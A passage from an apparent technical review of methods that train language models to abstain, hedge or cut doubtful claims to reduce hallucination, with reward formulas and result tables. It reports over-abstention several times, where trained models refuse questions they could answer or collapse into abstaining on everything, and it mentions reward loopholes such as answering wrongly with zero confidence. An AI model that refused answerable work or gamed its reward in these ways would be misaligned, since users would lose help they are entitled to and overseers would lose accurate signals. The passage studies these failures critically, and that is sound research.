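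The method draws its abstention examples from questions that have answers, but training also made the model refuse more unanswerable questions. On three sets of questions with false premises or invented concepts, the original LLaMA 7B refused 2% to 17% of the questions, and the trained version refused 95% to 99%. The model seems to have generalized from facts it didn't know to questions that have no answer. However, every question in these sets called for a refusal, so a model that abstained too readily would also have scored well.

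A method from August 2026 does without the answer key. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* measures a model's confidence in an answer of m tokens as

confidence = (1/m) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token m)]

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the logarithm of its typical probability per token, 0.6. The program ranks the training questions by this score. The training target is "I'm not sure" for the lowest-scoring questions and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest.

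The table shows the risk on 700 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The comparison method chose its abstention examples with an answer key.

| Model | Risk before training | Risk, examples chosen with answer key | Risk, examples chosen by confidence | Coverage of the confidence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
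| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The differences between the two methods are within the margin of error, which is wide at such low coverage. Qwen3 4B answered only about 63 of the 700 questions. Assuming the untrained model answered nearly every question, its correct answers fell from about 34% of all questions to 7% after training. The version with the answer key also abstained often, answering about 15% to 50% of questions across the six models. The researchers matched the coverage of the two versions only approximately, and the remaining gaps, if anything, favour the confidence version.

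The method cannot catch the model's confident errors. According to the paper, the model answered 36% of all questions incorrectly but too confidently to be flagged. This figure must refer to a setting with much higher coverage, since wrong answers make up at most 7% of all questions in the table. Training can even reinforce these errors, because the model is trained to repeat its confident answers. The IDK training of Cohen and colleagues targets such errors, but only because the training text supplies the correct word.

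### Rewards for answering and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the labels don't go out of date, because the model learns from its current replies. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and a program gives each a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

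In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. (They are a different group from the Wei and colleagues who made SimpleQA.) The error penalty is L = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The comparison within a group reproduces this threshold. Suppose that two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so abstaining is better than average and becomes more likely. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. For any penalty L, a group with R right and W wrong answers has a negative total when R − LW < 0, which means

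R / (R + W) < L / (1 + L)

The share of right answers among the attempts takes the place of the probability p in the rule for when to abstain.

If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1, a group that contains only those two has equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from it. Wei and colleagues found that this two-valued reward soon eliminated abstention. The next table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The R-Tuning version here relabels a question "I don't know" if none of 256 attempts was right. The last column is calculated from the others.

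| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 or −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning removed many wrong answers, but it removed right ones in the same proportion, as a coin toss would. TruthRL abstained about as often and kept nearly all the right answers. (R-Tuning did better with Qwen2.5 7B, where the risk fell from 73% to 54%, but that model then answered only a fifth of the questions.)

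Adding fixed labels for questions the model didn't know to TruthRL did not help. In one variant, abstaining received a reward of +1 on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. With documents supplied, wrong answers stayed at 19% of all questions, and the score (right minus wrong answers) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed.

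### Raising the penalty on logic puzzles

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, training a separate model for each of several values of the error penalty L. Their main test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which inhabitants of an island always tell the truth and which always lie. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants.

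| Penalty L in training | Answering pays above | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | abstained on every puzzle |

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% of the test puzzles right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves at most 3% wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained much more often on hard puzzles (60% to 95%) than on easy ones (5% to 10%).

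Training with a penalty of 10 nearly failed. After about 80 steps the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model never recovered. It could have solved many puzzles with more than the required 95% confidence, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 got over 99% of its answers right.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained the newer Qwen3.5 4B on difficult mathematics problems. The scores below are calculated from their results:

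| Penalty L in training | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 problems, L = 1 | Points per 100 problems, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. The penalty of 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but about 25 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are that harmful.

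A developer who wants several levels of caution therefore needs several models. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

Reinforced Hesitation has been compared with one kind of confidence threshold, applied to a model that had learned to state its confidence in words. On the mathematics problems, the two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized. But a threshold can also use scores other than stated confidence.

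### Splitting risk into answering and withholding

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the matched-coverage method described earlier. They tested three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), for nine settings in total. In each setting, they first compared TruthRL with selective answering on the same model before TruthRL training. At the same coverage, the average risk was 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for withholding answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

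A lower risk at the same coverage can come from answering better or from withholding better. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compare each reply with the starting model's answer to the same question. The number of wrong answers can fall because training corrects some, or because the system abstains on questions that the starting model got wrong. It rises when training spoils an answer that was right:

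wrong after = wrong before − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

If there are N questions and the coverage is c, the system answers cN of them and abstains on (1 − c)N. Dividing the equation by cN gives the risk:

r = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D

Here r₀ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. The answering gain A is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of answers given. The withholding precision D is the share of abstentions that are on questions the starting model got wrong. When the coverage and starting model are the same, only A and D can differ.

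Take Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where TruthRL's coverage was 72.7%. These are the counts per 1,000 questions, worked out from the published percentages:

| | TruthRL | Semantic entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Corrected minus spoiled | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers withheld, out of 273 abstentions | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers left | 118 | 161 |
| Risk, out of 727 answers | 16.2% | 22.1% |

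The threshold withheld slightly more wrong answers than TruthRL did. TruthRL had a lower risk because it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

The averages over all nine settings show the same pattern. Of TruthRL's abstentions, 84.3% fell on questions the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's answering gain averaged 5.1%, while a threshold's gain is zero because it cannot change any answers. *Towards Better Selective Classification* had found the same pattern in image classifiers with an abstention output.

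The result depends on a good confidence score. When the threshold used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. The published figures imply that withholding answers at random would have given about 55%, the starting models' average error rate. A nearly identical confidence score worked well in the August 2026 study, probably because Zhang and colleagues, unlike that study, had the models reason before answering. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the model gives that answer's tokens a probability close to 1, whether or not it is right.

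The split adds up exactly, but it does not fully separate two abilities. If training teaches a model a new fact and the model still abstains on the question, the abstention counts as a correctly withheld error because the starting model was wrong, even though the trained model could have answered.

### Training for accuracy, then adding a threshold

If TruthRL's advantage is that it answers better, a model trained only to answer better should match it once a threshold is added. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. They then decided which answers to withhold using either semantic entropy or a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

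The table gives the risk in each setting at TruthRL's coverage:

| Model | Questions | Coverage | Starting model, semantic entropy | TruthRL | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 50.6% | 46.3% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 19.7% | 33.2% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 22.1% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Natural Questions | 50.5% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |
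| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 20.1% | 28.5% | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 78.1% | 18.8% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 77.5% | 40.5% | 33.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 43.4% | 37.7% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 90.1% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

They also trained versions of TruthRL that earned −0.5 or +0.5 for abstaining, which makes 27 comparisons. Accuracy training with a probe had 1.5 points lower risk than TruthRL on average, but it had the lower risk in only 17 of the 27 comparisons. TruthRL did clearly better with Llama on PopQA, for example, where 27.9% of its answers were wrong, compared with 30.8% for accuracy training with a probe.

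The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model. With that model, accuracy training with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. With the other two models, it had lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. Five of the 27 differences were smaller than half a point. The comparisons also overlap, because the same nine accuracy-trained models appear in each group of nine.

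Grading errors add further uncertainty. The language model that graded the answers disagreed with human labels on 9% of 300 sampled replies, far more than the average gap of 1.5 points. But it was about equally unreliable for both kinds of training, so it probably did not favour either.

The results therefore show that abstention training has little advantage once the alternative also gets training, but not that a threshold is always better. The result is clearer for the older R-Tuning, which had an average risk of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for semantic entropy on the untrained model and 20.9% for accuracy training with a probe.

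Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially with Llama, so the choice of confidence score matters. A probe can adapt because developers refit it after training, using answers labelled right or wrong. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the average advantage over TruthRL shrank to 0.2 points.

### Limited control over coverage

A threshold also lets a developer choose the coverage after training. With TruthRL, the nearest equivalent is to change the reward for abstaining and train again. If abstaining earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore make the model much more cautious. Here is the coverage in three of the nine settings:

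| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 73.9% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 72.7% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose as the reward for abstaining rose, when it should have fallen.

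The risk figures make it unlikely that the models were nearly certain of being right or wrong on every question, a case in which the threshold would hardly matter. With a reward of +0.5 for abstaining, Qwen2.5's answers on Natural Questions were right only 62% of the time, so they earned about 0.25 points each, half of what abstaining would have earned.

The reward had more effect in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. When Llama 3.1 8B had documents to consult, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. So the reward sometimes gives a developer control over coverage, but a developer cannot rely on it.

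A confidence threshold added after TruthRL training can only lower coverage, because the model has produced no answer to the questions on which it abstained. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on Qwen3 8B by fitting a probe to the answers the model still gave. At low coverage, it sometimes did better than accuracy training with a probe.

### Why training can collapse into abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up abstaining on everything, as it did in the puzzle experiment with a penalty of 20. They treat the choice to answer as a gate. The model has a score v for answering, and a logistic function turns it into a probability g. If answering a question earns m points on average, the expected reward is gm, and its slope with respect to v is

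g(1 − g) × m

When g is 0.5, the factor g(1 − g) is 0.25. When g is 0.001, the factor is about 0.001, so the training signal is about 250 times weaker. A model that almost never answers therefore gets very little feedback showing that an answer would have been right.

Developers usually add a second term that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. One might expect this term to restore answering, but for the gate its pull is

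g(1 − g) × b × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original score and b sets the strength of the term. The same factor appears in both formulas, so the reward signal and the restoring pull disappear together.

Collapse requires that answering every question loses points on average, that different questions share the parameters that control the gate, and that the model chooses during training whether to abstain. If each question had its own gate, the model would learn to abstain only on the hard ones. With shared parameters, lowering the answer scores on hard questions also lowers them on easy ones. During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress.

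Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", which is close to a strict abstention class. They followed 500 separate questions on which the model was usually right. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

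In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed low for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. The temporary wave of abstention in the puzzle experiment may have been a milder case of the same collapse and recovery.

#### How the penalty can disappear

The division by the standard deviation in GRPO causes another problem. Suppose that one reply in a group of G is an answer with reward r, and all the others abstain and earn 0. The average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's result after subtraction and division is

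(r − r/G) / [|r|√(G − 1)/G] = ±√(G − 1)

With five replies, this is +2 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. So when answers are rare, training behaves as if the penalty were always 1. With a stated penalty of 9, it encourages answers that have a 60% chance of being right, although the rule requires 90%.

The same arithmetic may explain why changing TruthRL's reward had so little effect. When a group contains only two kinds of reply, the result depends only on which kind earns more and how many there are of each. If two replies abstain and two are wrong, the abstentions end up with +1 and the wrong answers with −1, whether abstaining earns −0.9 or +0.5. If abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, all four rewards are equal and the model has no reason to abstain. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 with five abstention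 rewards between −1 and 0. Coverage was almost complete at −1, dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little after that. They did not test this explanation, which could be done by training without the division. Mohamadi and colleagues left the division out in their puzzle experiment, and the penalty did affect how often their models abstained.

The vanishing signal explains these results less well. Qwen2.5 answered about 60% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training. Answering everything would therefore have gained points, so one of the conditions for collapse was missing. Yet coverage was just as insensitive on TriviaQA as on PopQA, where the model got about 80% wrong.

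#### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. A threshold on c then decides which answers to withhold once the model is in use. The first term is necessary because, without it, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers that it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

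With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Over-abstention and what reduces it

Some abstention training makes a model decline questions that it used to answer correctly, particularly outside the subject of its training. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and then tested it on school mathematics problems. The model solved 83.0% of the problems before training, but after R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Fine-tuning caused part of this drop, because ordinary fine-tuning without abstention also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%. When trained with TruthRL instead, the model solved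 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found a similar loss on ordinary trivia. They trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. The table gives the share of all questions that it answered correctly:

| Questions | Before training | R-Tuning | An and Xu's method |
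|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lowered scores by 8 points on the familiar questions and by 26 to 51 points on the others. An and Xu use reinforcement learning and judge each answer separately instead of labelling the whole question. The model gives ten answers to a question, each marked "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups them by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a reward if its group contains at least five of the ten, and an answer marked "unsure" earns one if its group is smaller. Correct answers earn an additional reward.

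This kept many more right answers, though some of the improvement probably came from the extra reward for accuracy. The method still lost 15 points on Natural Questions. On ParaRel, it was worse than R-Tuning at choosing when to abstain, with an abstention F-score of 67 compared with 80. It also rewards "sure" when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so confident errors remain a problem.

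Another approach is to change the reward for abstaining as the model learns. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first tested fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for abstaining, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On mathematics problems, the relatively strong Qwen3 8B almost never abstained at any of these rewards. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on nearly everything when the reward was 0.5 or more.

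UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets the encouragement to abstain by multiplying the result for a right answer by

W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

where R, W and U are the shares of replies that are right, wrong and abstaining. If two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two abstain, the factor is about +0.42, so abstaining becomes more likely. If two are right, one is wrong and five abstain, it is about −0.35, so abstaining becomes less likely.

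Before training, 45.8% of Llama's answers to the MATH500 problems were right. Training with a fixed reward of 0.8 raised this to 56.6%, but the model answered so rarely that its F-score fell from 45.8 to 12.7. Training with UCPO raised the share of right answers to 61.0% and the F-score to 52.0.

The improvement did not carry over to the factual questions used by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over the nine settings, 32.0% of UCPO's answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% for semantic entropy on the untrained models at the same coverage. With Qwen2.5, UCPO answered only 15% of Natural Questions but 37% of PopQA, although the starting model was wrong more often on PopQA. Zeng and colleagues had prevented a collapse into abstention on mathematics, but here their method often chose the wrong questions to abstain on.

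## Long answers made of many claims

The methods described so far either give a whole answer or withhold it. A biography may contain 50 claims, and a model with a single option to abstain must give all of them or none. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the biography has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one error. But on average 49 of the 50 claims are true, and abstaining discards those too.

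The points system can favor either abstaining or answering, depending on whether it scores the whole answer or each claim. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, the answer has a 0.36 chance of being right, and the system should abstain at any penalty L above about 0.57. When each claim is scored separately, the answer earns 49 − L points on average, so abstaining is better only if L is above 49.

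Errors tend to cluster. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 4B on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The model averaged 22.6 claims per answer, and 89.9% of its claims were right. If errors were independent, about 9% of answers of that length would be entirely right, but 38% of the model's answers were. Differences in length explain some of the gap, since short answers have fewer chances to go wrong. Clustering makes refusal more useful, because a system could reject the worst answers and keep the entirely correct ones, but many answers would still mix true and false claims.

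A model that doubts one claim in a long answer has several choices. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". If the model is unsure of the day, it could leave out the birth date or give only the year. It could also keep the date and mark it as doubtful, or stop writing when it reaches something it doesn't know.

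### Counting false claims

To measure hallucination in long text, researchers usually have a language model split each answer into short, self-contained claims. The Earhart sentence makes at least three claims, about her nationality, profession and birth date. Researchers then search for evidence and label each claim supported or unsupported. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported, which equals 100% minus the risk, counted by claim.

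A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true, because the search can miss evidence for it. Goren and colleagues compared their Wikipedia-based checker with 500 hand-assigned labels and found 92.2% precision and 90.5% recall. Checking everything by hand would be expensive, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 per response.

Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so an answer with a single true claim can score 100%. A long answer can also be true but useless. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

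To discourage both tricks, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward in three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × preference

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. "Preference" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set the importance of detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

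| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

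Judges least liked the version with the highest precision, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. Rewarding both precision and preference halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones, without an explicit option to abstain. Precision alone can be misleading. In the last row, precision is only about one point lower than in the row above, but each answer contains six more unsupported claims.

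Rewarding precision alone reduced the total number of claims only slightly, from about 46 to 40 per answer, and the number of supported claims rose. The +1 in the formula may have helped to prevent a larger drop, because it makes the reward slightly favour longer answers. An answer with only one claim earns 1/2 if the claim is true, while an answer with nine claims, all true, earns 9/10.

### How saying less raises the score

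An all-or-nothing reward has no such protection. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only if its answer contained no unsupported sentence, and compared this with rewards that also used a checklist for each question. Language models wrote the checklists, which divide the points an answer should cover into required and optional ones. The coverage score is

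0.8 × (share of required points covered)

until the answer covers every required point. The optional points then supply the remaining 0.2. An answer that covers three of five required points scores 0.48, however many optional points it includes. (This coverage measures how complete an answer is, not how many questions a system answers.)

The table shows averages over four factual benchmarks. "Clean" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

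| Reward | Qwen3 4B: clean | Checklist score | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: clean | Checklist score | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Clean answers only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Both | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| Both, plus preference | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

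Rewarding only clean answers roughly doubled their share, but much of this gain could come from models making fewer claims rather than more accurate ones. If Qwen had dropped claims at random, going from 16.0 to 11.7 per answer, and its errors were independent, its share of clean answers would have risen from 21.4% to 0.214^(11.7/16.0), or 32%, with no improvement in accuracy. The same calculation for the DeepSeek model gives 50%, which accounts for almost all of the reported gain. The effect would be smaller if errors were clustered.

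The combined reward improved the DeepSeek model. Its share of clean answers was almost as high as with the first reward, even though it made twice as many claims and covered far more of the checklist. With Qwen, adding the checklist eliminated most of the gain in clean answers.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar correction by measuring both precision and recall, the share of relevant true facts that an answer includes. Neither recall nor a count of claims fully captures vagueness. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the detail in biographies of 100 people or other subjects and found that a model trained to be factual wrote vaguer biographies overall than the original model.

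### Rewarding "I don't know" when there are no options to choose from

A reward for abstaining works only if the model sometimes abstains during training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* on medical multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option, and on mathematics problems where the model had to write its own answer. Each mathematics problem still has a single final answer, so this is only a step towards long text with many claims.

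These results are for Granite 3.3 2B. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1. Abstaining scored −0.25 in training, except in the last two free-answer results, where it scored −0.5. Some models first learned to abstain by imitating examples in which "I don't know" replaced either a random 30% of the answers or the answers to questions the model had got wrong (as in *R-Tuning*).

| Training | Multiple choice: right | Wrong | Abstained | Free answer: right | Wrong | Abstained |
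|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Rewards only | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random "I don't know" examples, then rewards | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| "I don't know" for own mistakes, then rewards | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

On multiple-choice questions, raising the reward for abstaining made the models abstain more. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers from the stronger model, Qwen3 4B, fell from 27% to 10%, and its right answers fell from 65% to 48%. Granite abstained on every question at that reward.

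Granite never learned to abstain on free-form answers from rewards alone. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, and the abstention rates support that explanation. Training compares groups of eight replies to the same question. If the model abstains 0.03% of the time, only about one group in 400 contains an abstention that the reward could encourage. At the multiple-choice rate of 6.6%, more than 40% of groups would contain one.

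Teaching abstention by example solved this problem but made the model worse at mathematics. With rewards alone, 34% of its answers were wrong. After the random examples, it answered only 61% of the problems and still got 43% of those wrong. It would score higher than the model trained with rewards alone only if the error penalty were above about 3.9. Each test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the loss of right answers is large.

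### Stopping part-way

A model often has more evidence about whether it will succeed once it has started writing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a system abstain at any token while it works on a problem. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining r. At each token, the system estimates

V = the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text so far

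and stops when V falls below r. This is the rule for short answers applied repeatedly, with r in place of L/(1 + L).

To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues trained a small network on the language model's internal state, using the usual cross-entropy loss. For training data, they let the language model finish many solutions and labelled every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. They did not change the language model, so it never learned to write the abstain token, which is an action added from outside.

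The experiments used Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The table shows accuracy on the 10% of competition problems that the system answered after abstaining on the other 90%. The middle columns show the best method that decided whether to abstain before writing, and the best that decided after 100 tokens.

| Model | No abstention | Decide before writing | Decide at token 100 | Decide at any token |
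|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The gain was smaller on school problems, which both models mostly got right already. Accuracy was 92% when they answered 90% of these problems and 87% to 88% when they answered all of them. A network trained on the school problems worked nearly as well on the competition problems as one trained on the competition problems themselves, so it had apparently learned more than the features of one dataset. The same method was also tested on preventing toxic text. When the system abstained on 30% of prompts, none of the remaining responses were toxic, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60% to achieve this.

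These comparisons do not include a confidence threshold applied after the model has finished, which could be more accurate because it uses the whole solution. Stopping early can also throw away a recoverable answer. Suppose r is 0.5 and V is now 0.4, but the next step will move V to either 0.9 or 0.1. Stopping now earns 0.5, while waiting one step earns 0.65 on average, because the system can still abstain if V falls. Stopping early is therefore useful mainly because it saves computation. On average, the system stopped in the first half of the text.

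Stopping is different in a biography because the claims already written can be kept, but there is some reason to stop early there too. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for five related facts in one request, on each of 600 topics. Accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Cutting every answer off after the third fact would raise the share of correct facts only from about 41% to 46%, so a system would still have to judge claims individually.

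### Removing a claim or making it less specific

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare these choices most directly in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (they are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who used a "reject" token). They had GPT-5.4 answer all 2,280 LongFact prompts, split the answers into 11,705 claims, and scored how well the available evidence supported each one. They then applied different policies to the same answers. In the table, "detail kept" counts a less specific version of a claim as 0.6 of the original. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

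| Policy | Claims kept | Supported | Detail kept | Unsupported claims removed | Supported claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | – | – |
| Refuse whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | about 770 | about 3,570 |
| Remove single claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | about 770 | about 110 |

Refusing whole answers and removing individual claims eliminated almost the same number of unsupported claims, but refusing lost about 30 times as many good ones. These answers averaged only five claims each, and refusing answers with 50 claims would probably lose even more good ones.

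Under another policy, the system could also replace a doubtful claim with a less specific one, for example by leaving out the exact year of an event. This kept 93.8% of the detail, and 98.7% of the claims were supported. The improvement over removing claims was small, partly because the system made only about 260 claims less specific. Huang and colleagues could also check claims against evidence, which is easier than asking a model to judge its own memory.

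Goren and colleagues tested the harder case with five models. Each model wrote an answer, split it into claims and stated its confidence in each one. For doubtful claims, it wrote a series of less specific versions, and a program chose the most specific version for which the model's confidence was above a threshold. The model then combined the chosen claims into text.

To measure how much information this loses, they looked at how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

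information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. By these counts, "born in London" carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while removing the claim keeps none.

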